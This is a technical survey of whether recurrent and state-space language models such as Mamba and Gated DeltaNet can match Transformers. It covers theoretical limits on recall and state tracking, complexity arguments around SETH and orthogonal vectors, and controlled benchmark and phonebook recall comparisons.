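A language model can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Once a recurrent model has read the prompt, everything it writes depends on the prompt only through its state at that point. Extra steps can help the model compute with what the state still holds, but they can't recover a phone number that the state has lost. If the question comes before the text, the model can search for the answer as it processes the text, and its state only has to keep that answer.

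*RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) proves that chain of thought makes recurrent models more powerful but does not close the gap with Transformers. Even with chain of thought, a recurrent model whose state is small compared with the input cannot solve tasks that require exact retrieval, such as associative recall. It also cannot decide whether a graph is a tree, a task that requires retrieval less obviously.

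They also proved that adding one Transformer layer is enough to close the gap. With that layer and chain of thought, a recurrent model can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The attention layer can look up anything the model has read or written, so the model's own text becomes a memory that grows as needed. The model has to keep a KV cache for that one layer. Like Nishikawa and Suzuki's theorem, this proves only that suitable weights exist, and does not establish whether training finds them. The chain of thought could also be extremely long.

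### Tasks that may need quadratic time

The limits discussed so far concern memory. *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (Alman and Yu, 2024) instead addresses computing time, and its argument covers any model whose work grows more slowly than the square of the input length, including fast approximations of attention.

They study the task of finding the least or most similar pair among n documents, each represented by a list of zeros and ones that records which of ℓ keywords it contains. The similarity of two documents is the inner product of their lists divided by the product of the lists' Euclidean lengths. For the least similar pair, they proved that for every ε > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm finishes within n²⁻ᵋ steps when ℓ = c log n. They also showed that one attention unit, with small feed-forward networks before and after it, can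 decide whether any pair's similarity is above or below a given threshold.

The lower bound assumed the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). SETH concerns the problem of finding values for n variables that make every clause in a logical formula true, where a clause is a condition such as "x or not y". It conjectured that when clauses may contain many variables, no algorithm does much better than trying all 2ⁿ combinations. OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted it in October 2026. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the new running time as 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n) for any fixed clause length. As n grows, that exponent falls below any fixed fraction of n.

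Alman and Yu's theorems thus lost their supporting assumption, but a weaker one could support some of them. The orthogonal vectors problem is to decide, given two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, whether some vector from the first list and some vector from the second never have a 1 in the same position. Under the orthogonal vectors conjecture, no method is substantially faster than checking all pairs, even when the vectors have only c log n entries.

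SETH implied this conjecture through a simple encoding. Split the variables of a formula into two halves. For each way of filling in one half, write a vector with a 1 for every clause that this half leaves unsatisfied. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* (2026) gives this example:

(x₁ or y₁) and (not x₁ or y₂) and (x₂ or not y₁)

Setting x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 satisfies the last two clauses and gives (1, 0, 0). Setting y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0 satisfies only the first clause and gives (0, 1, 1). No position holds a 1 in both vectors, so the two halves together satisfy the formula. A fast algorithm for orthogonal vectors would therefore yield a fast algorithm for formulas. Nobody knows how to turn a fast algorithm for formulas into one for orthogonal vectors, so the fast algorithms for formulas do not refute the orthogonal vectors conjecture.

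In November 2026, Chukhin wrote in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the conjecture was still open. The best known algorithm for vectors with c log n entries takes about n^(2 − 1/O(log c)) steps, so its advantage over checking all pairs shrinks as c grows.

The conjecture alone would be enough to support part of Alman and Yu's result. They proved that a single attention unit can solve the orthogonal vectors problem, which no subquadratic model can do if the conjecture is true. The conjecture also implies the bound for finding the least similar pair. Similarity here is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when two vectors have no 1 in common, so any algorithm that finds the least similar pair also solves orthogonal vectors. This argument doesn't work for the most similar pair, and Alman and Yu derived their theorems about that case from SETH.

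The conjecture now has less support. Fischer (2026), in *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False*, refuted another hypothesis from which researchers had derived the hardness of orthogonal vectors for vectors with more entries. According to Brunner and colleagues, a version of SETH with no limit on clause length is still open. The encoding works for clauses of any length, so this version still supports the hardness of the problem for longer vectors, but not for vectors with only c log n entries. *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT* proposes a new hypothesis that would restore a quadratic barrier for vectors whose length is a power of log n, but again not for vectors with only c log n entries. The older hypothesis that Brunner and colleagues recommend as a replacement is too weak to help, because it rules out only much faster algorithms for formulas.

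Chukhin also proved, without assuming any hypothesis, that circuits of AND and OR gates with any fixed depth need at least n²⁻ᵋ gates to solve orthogonal vectors when the vectors' length is a suitable power of log n. But such circuits are very bad at arithmetic, and must be enormous even to decide whether a long list contains an odd number of 1s. Fischer notes that the algorithms that refuted the other hypotheses were all algebraic, meaning that they add, subtract and multiply cleverly. Chukhin's theorem doesn't rule out an algebraic algorithm for orthogonal vectors, and after the autumn of 2026 it would be rash to assume that none exists.

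For pure models, the outcome hardly matters, because the counting argument already rules out a solution with a fixed-size state. Suppose every vector in the first list has 1s in exactly half of its entries, and the second list contains the opposite of another such vector y, with every 0 and 1 swapped. A vector from the first list has no 1 in common with the opposite of y only if it equals y, so the model must determine whether y was in the first list. Since y could be any such vector, the state must record which vectors the first list contains. If it contains n of 2n possible vectors, this takes about 2n bits, which exceeds the capacity of a fixed-size state once n is large enough, however long the model computes.

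Refuting SETH would therefore matter mainly for models whose memory grows with the input but whose computation stays below quadratic, such as approximations of attention. It would also make little difference to a hybrid with full attention in some layers, because that attention already takes quadratic time, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### Tracking a changing situation

Recurrent models have a theoretical advantage at state tracking, which means following a series of changes. For example, a model might be told which of five cups hides a ball, given a list of n swaps between pairs of cups, and asked where the ball ends up. The order of the swaps matters. If the ball starts under cup 1, swapping cups 1 and 2 and then cups 2 and 3 puts it under cup 3, while the opposite order puts it under cup 2. Merrill and colleagues point out that following the values of variables in a program is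 also state tracking.

A Transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in the class TC⁰, which are those solvable by circuits of constant depth and polynomial size that may include majority-vote gates. Tracking five cups is among the hardest problems in the class NC¹, whose circuits may get deeper as the input grows. Most theorists believe that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fixed Transformer can track the cups correctly for every number of swaps. The refutation of SETH doesn't directly affect this conjecture, because a faster algorithm for formulas doesn't make shallow circuits more powerful.

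Despite this limit, a Transformer with dozens of layers has enough depth in principle to track any realistic number of swaps. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 7 rounds for 128 swaps and 20 for a million. Alman and Yu cite earlier work showing that Transformers can follow this kind of process with a number of layers that grows only as log n. A Transformer can also write down the position of the cups after each swap, so the limit applies only when it has to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

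A model that has a state can't necessarily do state tracking. According to Merrill and colleagues, an earlier paper by Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed that S4 and Mamba are also confined to TC⁰. Mamba's update shrinks each number in the state separately, so it can't exchange two of them, as tracking a swap of two cups requires. The earlier paper also showed that a linear recurrent model can track the cups if its update mixes the numbers in the state and depends on the current token.

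Gated DeltaNet's update does both, but the original version still can't swap two numbers. Suppose the state contains 5 and 3, the key is (1, −1)/√2, and the erasing strength β is 1. The update removes the state's component along the key, which is the difference between the two numbers. Both become 4, so the state no longer shows which was larger. Grazzi and colleagues proposed the doubled erasing term that Olmo Hybrid uses. It gives the update matrix an eigenvalue of −1, so the update subtracts the difference twice and turns 5 and 3 into 3 and 5.

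### Combining tracking with recall

Merrill and colleagues prove that, assuming TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, a hybrid can solve a task that neither a pure recurrent model nor a Transformer can. In this task, which they call state-based recall, the model receives a long list of bits, five variables that each give a position in the list, and a series of swaps among the variables. It has to report the bit at the position the first variable gives after all the swaps. A pure recurrent model fails when the list is too long for its state, and a Transformer fails, under the same assumption, when there are too many swaps.

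A hybrid can solve the task by switching layer types once, in either order. Gated DeltaNet layers can track the five variables first, and an attention layer can then look up the bit. Or attention can look up all five bits first, and the Gated DeltaNet layers can then track how the swaps rearrange them.

A second theorem extends this result from one task to a whole class. Merrill and colleagues let the model append blank tokens to its input, which give it extra room for computation. With enough of them, a hybrid of fixed depth can solve every problem in NC¹, such as evaluating a long expression built from "and" and "or". A Transformer with the same blank tokens remains within TC⁰. The proof uses Barrington's 1986 result that every problem in NC¹ reduces to a long series of rearrangements of five objects. Attention layers convert the problem into this series, and recurrent layers carry out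 the rearrangements.

Merrill and colleagues then trained a Transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet and a hybrid on each task, written as short programs. They repeated the tests with the two recurrent designs in their original form, without the doubled erasing term. For the two tracking tasks, the training programs included some of the intermediate values. The table gives accuracy at 128 swaps, 128 bits, or both, and uses words where the paper describes a curve in general terms.

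| Model | State tracking (guessing: 20%) | Recall (guessing: 50%) | State-based recall (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | falls rapidly with length | near-perfect | falls with length |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet, doubled term | near-perfect | 68% | falls with length |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet, original | 22% | 67% | weak |
| Hybrid, doubled term | near-perfect | perfect | near-perfect |
| Hybrid, original | 36% | perfect | 57% |

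The results match the theory's prediction, and they isolate the effect of the doubled term well because the two versions of each recurrent design differ only in that term. The theorems explain the failures less well. Merrill and colleagues attribute the pure model's poor recall to its bounded state, but 128 bits fit in eight 16-bit numbers. The limit on how many separate keys a head can read and the difficulty of learning the task are both more plausible causes. The Transformer's failure at 128 swaps calls for the same caution, because seven rounds of pairing could in principle handle that many. The tests show what these models learned from this training, at lengths too short for the proofs to rule out success.

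Merrill and colleagues note that Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen3.5, hybrids that companies already use, all have Gated DeltaNet layers without the doubled term in the update. Their recurrent layers still save memory, but the tracking results for Olmo Hybrid don't apply to them.

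## Do models without attention predict text as well as Transformers?

In ordinary text, most words depend on grammar, general knowledge and the last few sentences, all of which a fixed-size state can hold. Researchers measure text prediction by perplexity and by benchmarks, which count how many questions a model answers correctly. Perplexity reflects how uncertain a model is about unseen text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Perplexities can be compared only between models that use the same test text and split it into tokens in the same way.

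### The first comparisons

The 2023 Mamba paper trained pure Mamba models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text, and compared them with existing models, chiefly Pythia. The accuracy figures below are averages over six benchmarks of sentence completion, everyday reasoning and school science.

| Model | Type | Perplexity on the Pile | Average accuracy |
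|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 1.4B | Pure SSM | 6.80 | 59.7% |
| Pythia, 1.4B | Transformer | 7.51 | 55.2% |
| Mamba, 2.8B | Pure SSM | 6.22 | 63.3% |
| Pythia, 2.8B | Transformer | 6.73 | 59.1% |
| Pythia, 6.9B | Transformer | 6.51 | 61.7% |
| RWKV, 7.4B | Pure recurrent | 6.31 | 62.5% |

The 2.8B Mamba did better than a Pythia model with more than twice as many parameters. The two had the same training data and budget but different training recipes. Mamba's recipe used a peak learning rate five times as high as GPT-3's, along with other changes that newer Transformers had made popular. In the Mamba paper's experiments, the recipe alone greatly improved Hyena, another design without attention, so some of Mamba's lead over Pythia probably comes from the recipe.

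Mamba also matched a Transformer that used the improved recipe. This was a fairer test, but the largest models in that experiment were trained on only 26 billion tokens, less than a tenth as many as Pythia.

### NVIDIA's test at 8 billion parameters

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) was the first large controlled comparison. It came from NVIDIA, and its co-authors included Mamba's inventors. The researchers trained a Transformer, a Mamba, a Mamba-2 and a hybrid, each with between 8.15 and 8.66 billion parameters. All four models trained on the same data, which was 70% English, 15% other languages and 15% code, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. They also used the same settings, because small trials had suggested that Mamba works best with settings similar to a Transformer's.

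The team ran the comparison with 1.1 trillion training tokens and again with 3.5 trillion, leaving the original Mamba out of the longer run because it trained almost three times as slowly as Mamba-2. In the table, "five benchmarks" is the average score on tests of everyday reasoning and school science. MMLU is an exam on subjects from law to physics, with four answer options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%.

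| Training tokens | Model | Five benchmarks | MMLU, no examples | MMLU, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 trillion | Transformer | 67.9% | 38.3% | 46.3% |
| 1.1 trillion | Mamba | 68.1% | 28.6% | 28.0% |
| 1.1 trillion | Mamba-2 | 68.6% | 28.9% | 29.2% |
| 3.5 trillion | Transformer | 68.1% | 45.7% | 50.1% |
| 3.5 trillion | Mamba-2 | 70.6% | 47.3% | 48.7% |

The models without attention matched or beat the Transformer on the five benchmarks, but they scored barely above chance on MMLU after training on 1.1 trillion tokens.

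Waleffe and colleagues found out why by changing the format of the questions. In the standard format, the prompt lists the options under the letters A to D, and the model's answer is the letter it gives the highest probability. In the "cloze" format, the prompt leaves out the options, and the test compares the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each answer. With five examples in the cloze format, the Transformer scored 39.2%, Mamba 39.3% and Mamba-2 38.2%.

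The pure models therefore knew about as much as the Transformer but could not use the lettered format. If a question asks for the capital of Australia and option C is Canberra, a model that knows the answer still has to find "Canberra" among the options and pick the letter beside it. Waleffe and colleagues suggest that attention layers are especially good at this kind of routing, above all when the prompt includes solved examples. Consistent with this, after training on 1.1 trillion tokens, five examples raised the Transformer's score by 8 points and Mamba-2's by 0.3.

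In the longer run, Mamba-2 learned the format. It beat the Transformer with no examples in the prompt but trailed by 1.4 points with five, because the Transformer still gained more from examples (4.4 points against 1.5). Mamba-2 probably improved because it had more training data, though the longer run also used batches four times as large and a learning rate three times as high.

Mamba-2 beat the Transformer on ten of the 13 scores from the full set of 12 benchmarks (MMLU counts twice), and averaged 54.7% against 53.2%. It trailed on MMLU with examples and, by less than 2 points each, on RACE and SQuAD, which both consist of questions about a passage in the prompt. It led by 6 points on PubMedQA, which also supplies a passage, so it is not generally weak at reading short texts. It was much more clearly weak at looking up a number in a phone book, and the longer training did not fix this.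 The hybrid, with four attention layers, had the highest average of the three models, 55.8%.

### Mamba-3

By 2026 both sides of the comparison had changed. Besides letting the update rotate the state, Lahoti and colleagues made two other changes to Mamba's recurrence. Mamba-2 writes only the current token into the state at each step, while Mamba-3 writes a blend of the current token and the previous one:

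hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + βₜBₜ₋₁xₜ₋₁ + γₜBₜxₜ

The decay αₜ is exp(ΔₜAₜ), as before. The weights are γₜ = λₜΔₜ and βₜ = (1 − λₜ)Δₜαₜ, where the layer computes λₜ, between 0 and 1, from the data. When λₜ = 1, the middle term vanishes and the update becomes Mamba-2's rule. The blend follows from a more accurate way of turning the underlying differential equation into discrete steps. Together with small learned offsets in B and C, it also removed the need for the short convolution that most recurrent language models place before the recurrence.

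The rotation lets the state follow simple changes, such as whether a list has contained an odd or even number of 1s so far. A layer can turn a pair of numbers in its state by half a circle at every 1, so the pair points one way when the count is even and the opposite way when it is odd. When Lahoti and colleagues trained models on short lists and tested them on longer ones, Mamba-3 solved the task perfectly and Mamba-2 did no better than guessing.

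The third change, an optional variant, is meant to reduce the time that arithmetic units are idle, which slows recurrent models during generation. At each step, the variant writes four vectors into the state instead of one. The state stays the same size, so the accelerator moves little more data but does more useful computation on each load. Lahoti and colleagues shrank the variant's feed-forward blocks to keep its parameter count comparable.

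Every design was trained on the same 100 billion tokens of educational web text, using the same procedure and sequences of 2,048 tokens. Only the Transformer in the table uses attention. Accuracy is the average over seven benchmarks.

| Model | Perplexity, 180M | Perplexity, 1.5B | Accuracy, 180M | Accuracy, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.89 | 10.51 | 42.8% | 55.4% |
| Mamba-2 | 16.76 | 10.47 | 42.9% | 55.7% |
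| Gated DeltaNet | 16.52 | 10.45 | 43.2% | 55.8% |
| Mamba-3 | 16.59 | 10.35 | 43.4% | 56.4% |
| Mamba-3, four vectors | 16.46 | 10.24 | 43.5% | 57.6% |

The Transformer had the highest perplexity at these sizes and at the two in between, 440 and 880 million parameters. At 1.5 billion parameters, Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet beat it by only about half a per cent in perplexity and less than half a point in accuracy. Only the four-vector version of Mamba-3 led by more than 2 points. The models were small and trained on short sequences, and the team that invented Mamba-3 ran the comparison.

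### When the recurrent designs disagree

Merrill and colleagues, who did not invent any of the designs, ran a similar test while choosing the layers for Olmo Hybrid. They trained pure models at seven sizes with the same data and optimiser settings, using about 160 tokens per parameter. They measured the average number of bits each model needs to encode one byte of the correct answers to questions in maths, code and general knowledge (lower is better).

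| Nominal size | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60M | 1.155 | 1.146 | 1.080 |
| 100M | 1.037 | 1.036 | 0.990 |
| 190M | 0.950 | 0.941 | 0.895 |
| 370M | 0.839 | 0.843 | 0.795 |
| 600M | 0.781 | 0.787 | 0.761 |
| 760M | 0.747 | 0.750 | 0.722 |
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.718 | 0.677 |

Mamba-2 matched the Transformer at the smallest sizes but was 5% worse at the largest. Gated DeltaNet was better than the Transformer at every size, but its lead shrank from 6.5% at 60 million parameters to 0.7% at a billion. Tests on small models can therefore make both designs look better than they would at larger sizes, and a result for one model without attention is weak evidence about another.

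The sizes are only nominal because Merrill and colleagues gave each design the same number of layers and heads and the same width, which left the models with different numbers of parameters. Gated DeltaNet has more parameters than the Transformer, which may explain part of its lead. They also added feed-forward blocks, which standard Mamba-2 lacks, to their Mamba-2 model because it did worse without them.

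Gated DeltaNet's advantage does not seem to come from its ability to track a changing situation. Merrill and colleagues also trained its original form, which lacks the doubled erasing term needed to swap two stored numbers, and it predicted text slightly better at six of the seven sizes. The advantage may come from Gated DeltaNet's ability to replace a single association without fading the rest, but the experiment did not isolate that.

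Another controlled comparison found the opposite, with Mamba-2 ahead of the Transformer. Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *M²RNN*, trained every model on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, in the same order. The larger models were mixture-of-experts models, which had 7 billion parameters but used only 1.1 billion for any one token. On Wikipedia text, the larger Mamba-2 had a perplexity of 13.73 (lower is better), Gated DeltaNet 13.89 and the Transformer 14.94. Their average accuracies on ten benchmarks were 65.2%, 64.3% and 61.8%, respectively.

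The Transformer's deficit here is much larger than in the other studies. Mishra and colleagues also trained a GRU, a type of recurrent network from 2014 that Transformers displaced years ago, and in the larger setting it beat the Transformer too, with a perplexity of 14.80 and an accuracy of 64.4%. Either the Transformer was a weak baseline, perhaps because all the designs used the same training settings, or these short benchmarks require so little from the context that almost any design can do well on them. Both explanations make Mamba-2's lead weaker evidence that it predicts text better than Transformers.

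Merrill and colleagues tested models on maths and code as well as general questions, while Mishra and colleagues tested mostly common sense and school science. That may explain why the two groups rank Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet differently, but nobody has run both sets of tests on the same models.

### Taking attention out of a trained Transformer

A model without attention doesn't have to learn from scratch. It can learn to imitate a Transformer that has already been trained, a method called distillation. Earlier attempts to distil a Transformer directly into a Mamba model often lost much of the Transformer's quality, so researchers frequently kept some attention layers. *Attention to Mamba* (Moudgil, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, describes a way to remove all of these layers with a small increase in perplexity.

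The method uses the close relation between attention and Mamba-2. The first stage replaces softmax attention with linear attention. Each layer learns a small function φ that makes φ(query)·φ(key) approximate the exponential in softmax attention, so that the new layer's output points in nearly the same direction as the old layer's.

In the second stage, Moudgil and colleagues build a Mamba layer that starts out computing exactly this linear attention. B acts as the transformed key, C acts as the transformed query, and the decay starts at 1, so earlier contributions to the state don't fade. They set Mamba's extra gate and convolution to have no effect at first. Further training then adjusts everything, including the decay. Because the student begins close to the teacher, it has much less to learn than a Mamba with random weights.

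The teacher was a Pythia model with a billion parameters, and distillation used 10 billion tokens, about a thirtieth of the number originally used to train Pythia. The student's perplexity was 14.01, 1% higher than the teacher's 13.86. These figures correct an earlier version of the paper, in which a programming error had kept the decay from training properly. The student's scores on other benchmarks were mostly close to the teacher's, but Moudgil and colleagues report that gaps remained on tasks that depend more on recall from the context.

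The experiment shows that a recurrent layer can imitate most of what a Transformer of this size does on average text. But this Pythia is a modest standard, since a Mamba with 790 million parameters had a lower perplexity on the Pile in the 2023 comparison (7.33 against 7.82).

### What an average can hide

A model's perplexity can be within 1% of a Transformer's even when its recall is clearly worse, because perplexity averages over all tokens, and few of them require looking something up. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token.

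Suppose that one token in a thousand is a digit of a phone number that appeared earlier. A Transformer that retrieves the number gives each correct digit a probability of 0.95, while a model that has not retained it gives each of the ten possible digits 0.1. The second model's loss on that token is higher by ln(0.95/0.1), or about 2.25. Averaged over a thousand tokens, the difference is 0.00225, which raises a perplexity of 10 to about 10.02.

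In the experiment by Lahoti and colleagues, Mamba-3 had a perplexity of 10.35 and the Transformer 10.51 (lower is better). That gap is about seven times as large as the penalty for failing to recall every phone number in the text, so a model with that failure could still have the better perplexity if it predicted ordinary words slightly better.

Lahoti and colleagues tested their 1.5B models on extracting facts from semi-structured and unstructured documents of at most 2,048 tokens, the length on which the models had trained. On the FDA test, the Transformer scored 58.4, Mamba-3 23.4 and its four-vector variant 29.3. On SWDE, the scores were 48.9, 28.5 and 36.3. Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet also scored poorly. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Mamba-3 trailed the Transformer by only 3 points, and on DROP, which tests simple reasoning about a passage, it was a point ahead.

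Averages over benchmarks can hide failures in the same way. At 1.1 trillion training tokens, Mamba-2 trailed the Transformer by 17 points on MMLU with examples, but by only 3.3 points on average across NVIDIA's main tests. When Waleffe and colleagues left MMLU out of the average, Mamba-2 had a small lead. Many popular benchmarks consist of short questions that are good tests of what the model learned in training but poor tests of its memory for the prompt.

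### Larger models without attention

Openly released models show a similar pattern at 7 billion parameters, though without the same controls. Merrill and colleagues compared Olmo 3 7B with Falcon Mamba, a pure SSM of the same size. Both were trained on about 6 trillion tokens, but on different data.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Falcon Mamba | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | Last word of a short passage | 80.9 | 68.8 |
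| HellaSwag | Plausible continuation | 81.9 | 77.7 |
| Jeopardy | General knowledge | 67.1 | 60.3 |
| SQuAD | Finding an answer in a passage | 75.9 | 93.6 |
| DROP | Reasoning over a passage | 41.6 | 71.5 |
| GSM8K | School maths problems | 57.1 | 75.2 |

Falcon Mamba is better at continuing a text and at general knowledge, but far worse where it has to work with details in a passage. It can still lead on LAMBADA because the passages are short, so its state has to hold the right word only briefly. Its weaker maths results could easily come from the training data, since developers differ greatly in how much mathematical text they include. Falcon Mamba scored 0.1 on HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, but 37.5 on MBPP, a similar test, so the HumanEval score looks more like a fault in the test setup than a lack of ability.

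Merrill and colleagues included one other model without attention, xLSTM 7B, which uses a different gated recurrence. It scored much lower than Falcon Mamba on nearly every test, but it had trained on only about 2 trillion tokens.

Pure models have not grown much since. When Yarden and colleagues studied retrieval in Mamba-2 in October 2026, they used the 8B model NVIDIA trained for the 2024 comparison and Codestral-Mamba, a 7.3B coding model. Companies had by then released hybrids with more than 100 billion parameters. The controlled evidence that pure models predict text as well as Transformers therefore stops at about 8 billion parameters. Mamba-2's growing deficit in the Olmo experiments is a reason to doubt that the result would hold for every design at larger sizes.

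## Why do models without attention struggle to look things up in their context?

Pure state space models do much worse than Transformers on tests that ask for a specific item from the context. Researchers have two main explanations. The fixed-size state may not have room for everything in the prompt, or the model may fail to detect in time which parts it should keep.

### The phonebook test

In the phonebook test, which Jelassi and colleagues introduced, a model reads a list of random names and phone numbers and then has to give one person's number. A typical entry is:

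John Doe: 3948874628

Waleffe and colleagues ran the test on their 8-billion-parameter models, with two solved examples before the real question. They averaged 20 random trials at each length. All the models had been trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Training tokens | Result when the question follows the phonebook |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba and Mamba-2, pure | 1.1 trillion | Errors begin at about 500 tokens |
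| Mamba-2, pure | 3.5 trillion | Unreliable beyond about 1,000 tokens |
| Transformer | 1.1 or 3.5 trillion | Nearly perfect up to 4,096 tokens |
| Hybrid with four attention layers | 3.5 trillion | Perfect up to about 5,500 tokens |

A phonebook entry takes roughly 15 tokens, so a 1,000-token phonebook has about 65 entries. Each phone number is ten random digits, or 33 bits, so all 65 come to about 2,200 bits. The state in each of Mamba-2's 56 layers has more than a million numbers, so the phonebook would fit many times over.

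The wrong answers usually shared several digits with the correct number, in the right positions, which Waleffe and colleagues call "fuzzy memory". The state had kept an approximate record of the entries, but an answer with seven of ten digits correct still counts as wrong.

The researchers also tried a reversed version, in which the prompt names the person before the phonebook begins, so the model needs to remember only one number. The pure models did better, but their accuracy still fell well before 4,096 tokens and stayed below the Transformer's. Limited memory cannot easily explain this failure.

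### Recall in ordinary text

Phonebooks are an extreme case, but ordinary text also contains many small lookups. If an article about musicals has introduced Tim Rice, the word after a later "Tim" is probably "Rice". *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much these lookups matter by training 17 models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile. The models included Transformers as well as Hyena, H3 and RWKV, which have no attention and weight earlier tokens mainly by distance, much as S4 does.

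They counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair of tokens that had already occurred in the same text but was rare in the training data. Only 6.4% of tokens were recall tokens, but on average they accounted for 82% of the gap in perplexity between the Transformers and the other designs. The table shows perplexity for models with about 360 million parameters (lower is better).

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
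|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| RWKV | 9.79 | 3.82 | 10.51 |
| Hyena | 10.07 | 3.83 | 10.75 |
| H3 | 10.38 | 4.81 | 11.00 |

RWKV predicted tokens that did not require recall slightly better than the Transformer did, so its whole deficit came from recall. On recall tokens, even a Hyena model twenty times as large as a 70-million-parameter Transformer did worse, with a perplexity of 3.43 against the Transformer's 2.41.

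These results surprised Arora and colleagues because the same designs had passed earlier laboratory tests of recall. In those tests, the model answered one question, always at the same position, about fewer than 50 different symbols. Real text requires many lookups, at varying distances, over a large vocabulary. Arora and colleagues therefore proposed multi-query associative recall, in which a model reads pairs such as

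A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2

and then has to fill in A ? C ? F ? E ? B ? with 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3.

Two-layer models were trained to find the pair in a sequence that matched a question, with 8,192 symbols and sequences of 64 to 512 tokens. Attention solved the task at every length with vectors of 64 numbers. The other designs exceeded 90% accuracy only when their vectors had at least as many numbers as the sequence had tokens, so their memory had to grow with the text. Fixed weights based on distance are poorly suited to this task because the distance between a question and its matching pair changes from one example to the next.

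This study did not include Mamba, whose selective update is not restricted to fixed weights. *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (Park et al., 2024) tested Mamba on a harder version of the task that replaced the symbols with fresh random vectors. With only 32 pairs to remember, small Mamba models still made large errors in every setting, while Transformers of similar size solved the task easily.

### Longer items and more competitors

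The difficulty also depends on what the model has to retrieve. Ghriss and Chakraborty (2026), in *Kernelized Linear Attention*, trained several models with 340 million parameters on the same 15 billion tokens, changing only the layer that moves information between tokens. They tested the models on RULER, a public benchmark in which a model reads filler text with an item hidden in it and must give the item at the end. They describe the items as a word, a seven-digit number and a 128-bit identifier. KATA, their own design, is a linear attention layer with a fixed-size state. Each cell gives accuracy in texts of about 1,000 and 2,000 tokens.

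| Model | Type | Word | Number | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Attention | 100% / 99.2% | 100% / 100% | 95.6% / 93.0% |
| Gated DeltaNet | Pure | 99.6% / 95.4% | 38.4% / 74.8% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| KATA-M1 | Pure | 99.4% / 99.0% | 98.6% / 91.0% | 75.8% / 45.8% |
| KATA-M2 | Pure | 100% / 97.4% | 100% / 93.4% | 91.0% / 61.6% |

Gated DeltaNet almost always found the word and almost never the identifier. This is partly because an answer counts only if the whole item is correct. A model that gets each digit right 87% of the time, independently, would get a seven-digit number right 38% of the time but a 32-digit identifier right only about 1% of the time. At 1,000 tokens, that nearly accounts for the drop from 38.4% for numbers to 0.4% for identifiers. At 2,000 tokens it does not, because the score for numbers is higher and the same calculation gives about 26% for identifiers,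 more than the model scored. Each digit of an identifier therefore also seems harder to get right than each digit of a number.

The gap between recall of words and recall of numbers needs more caution, because RULER's standard settings appear to hide a number in both of the first two tests and change only the filler text. If Ghriss and Chakraborty used those settings, the drop from 99.6% to 38.4% reflects the change in filler text. Gated DeltaNet's recall of numbers also nearly doubled when the text became longer, the opposite of what one would expect if its state were simply filling up.

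A much larger model without attention can find identifiers, so the failure to find them is not a fixed limit of such models. Waleffe and colleagues ran RULER on their 8-billion-parameter models, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, with texts of about 4,000 tokens. Some versions of the text contain decoys, which are similar items with different labels.

| What the model has to find | Mamba-2, pure | Transformer |
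|---|---|---|
| A number in filler text | 98.0% | 100% |
| An identifier in filler text | 83.0% | 75.3% |
| A number, with a few decoys | 40.3% | 99.5% |
| An identifier, surrounded by decoys | 5.5% | 58.0% |

Mamba-2 beat the Transformer at finding a single identifier but did far worse once there were decoys. A long random string stands out from ordinary prose, so a model can store it accurately before any question arrives. With decoys, the model can't tell which string will matter, so it has to store all of them. A phonebook consists entirely of decoys, which is probably why Mamba-2 does so much worse on it than on a single hidden item.

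### Is the state too small?

Ghriss and Chakraborty argue that the limit is the number of keys a state can keep apart. Suppose a linear attention layer stores T associations under keys with p dimensions, and the keys are spread as evenly as possible. Once T exceeds p, the keys must overlap, and the average squared overlap between two of them is at least

(T − p) / (p(T − 1))

Looking up one key returns its own value at full strength, plus each of the T − 1 other values in proportion to how much its key overlaps with the one looked up. If the values are unrelated, the total power of this interference is (T − 1) times the squared overlap, or (T − p)/p. The interference is as strong as the correct value when T = 2p, which is 128 associations for 64-dimensional keys. A model can often still pick out the right token beyond that point, but by a smaller margin.

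KATA reduces the interference by squaring the overlaps. It replaces each key u with the matrix uuᵀ, and the overlap between two such matrices is the square of the overlap between the original keys, so 0.2 becomes 0.04. With 1,000 associations and 64 dimensions, the interference falls from about 15 times the power of the correct value to about a fifth of it. This requires a larger state. In the small models that Ghriss and Chakraborty used for synthetic tests, Gated DeltaNet's state held 8,192 numbers and KATA-M2's held 135,168.

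KATA recalls identifiers much better than Gated DeltaNet, which is evidence that separable keys matter, though the two also differ in how they handle position and forgetting. KATA-M2 predicted Wikipedia text worse, with a perplexity of 30.0, against 28.4 for Gated DeltaNet and 27.6 for the Transformer.

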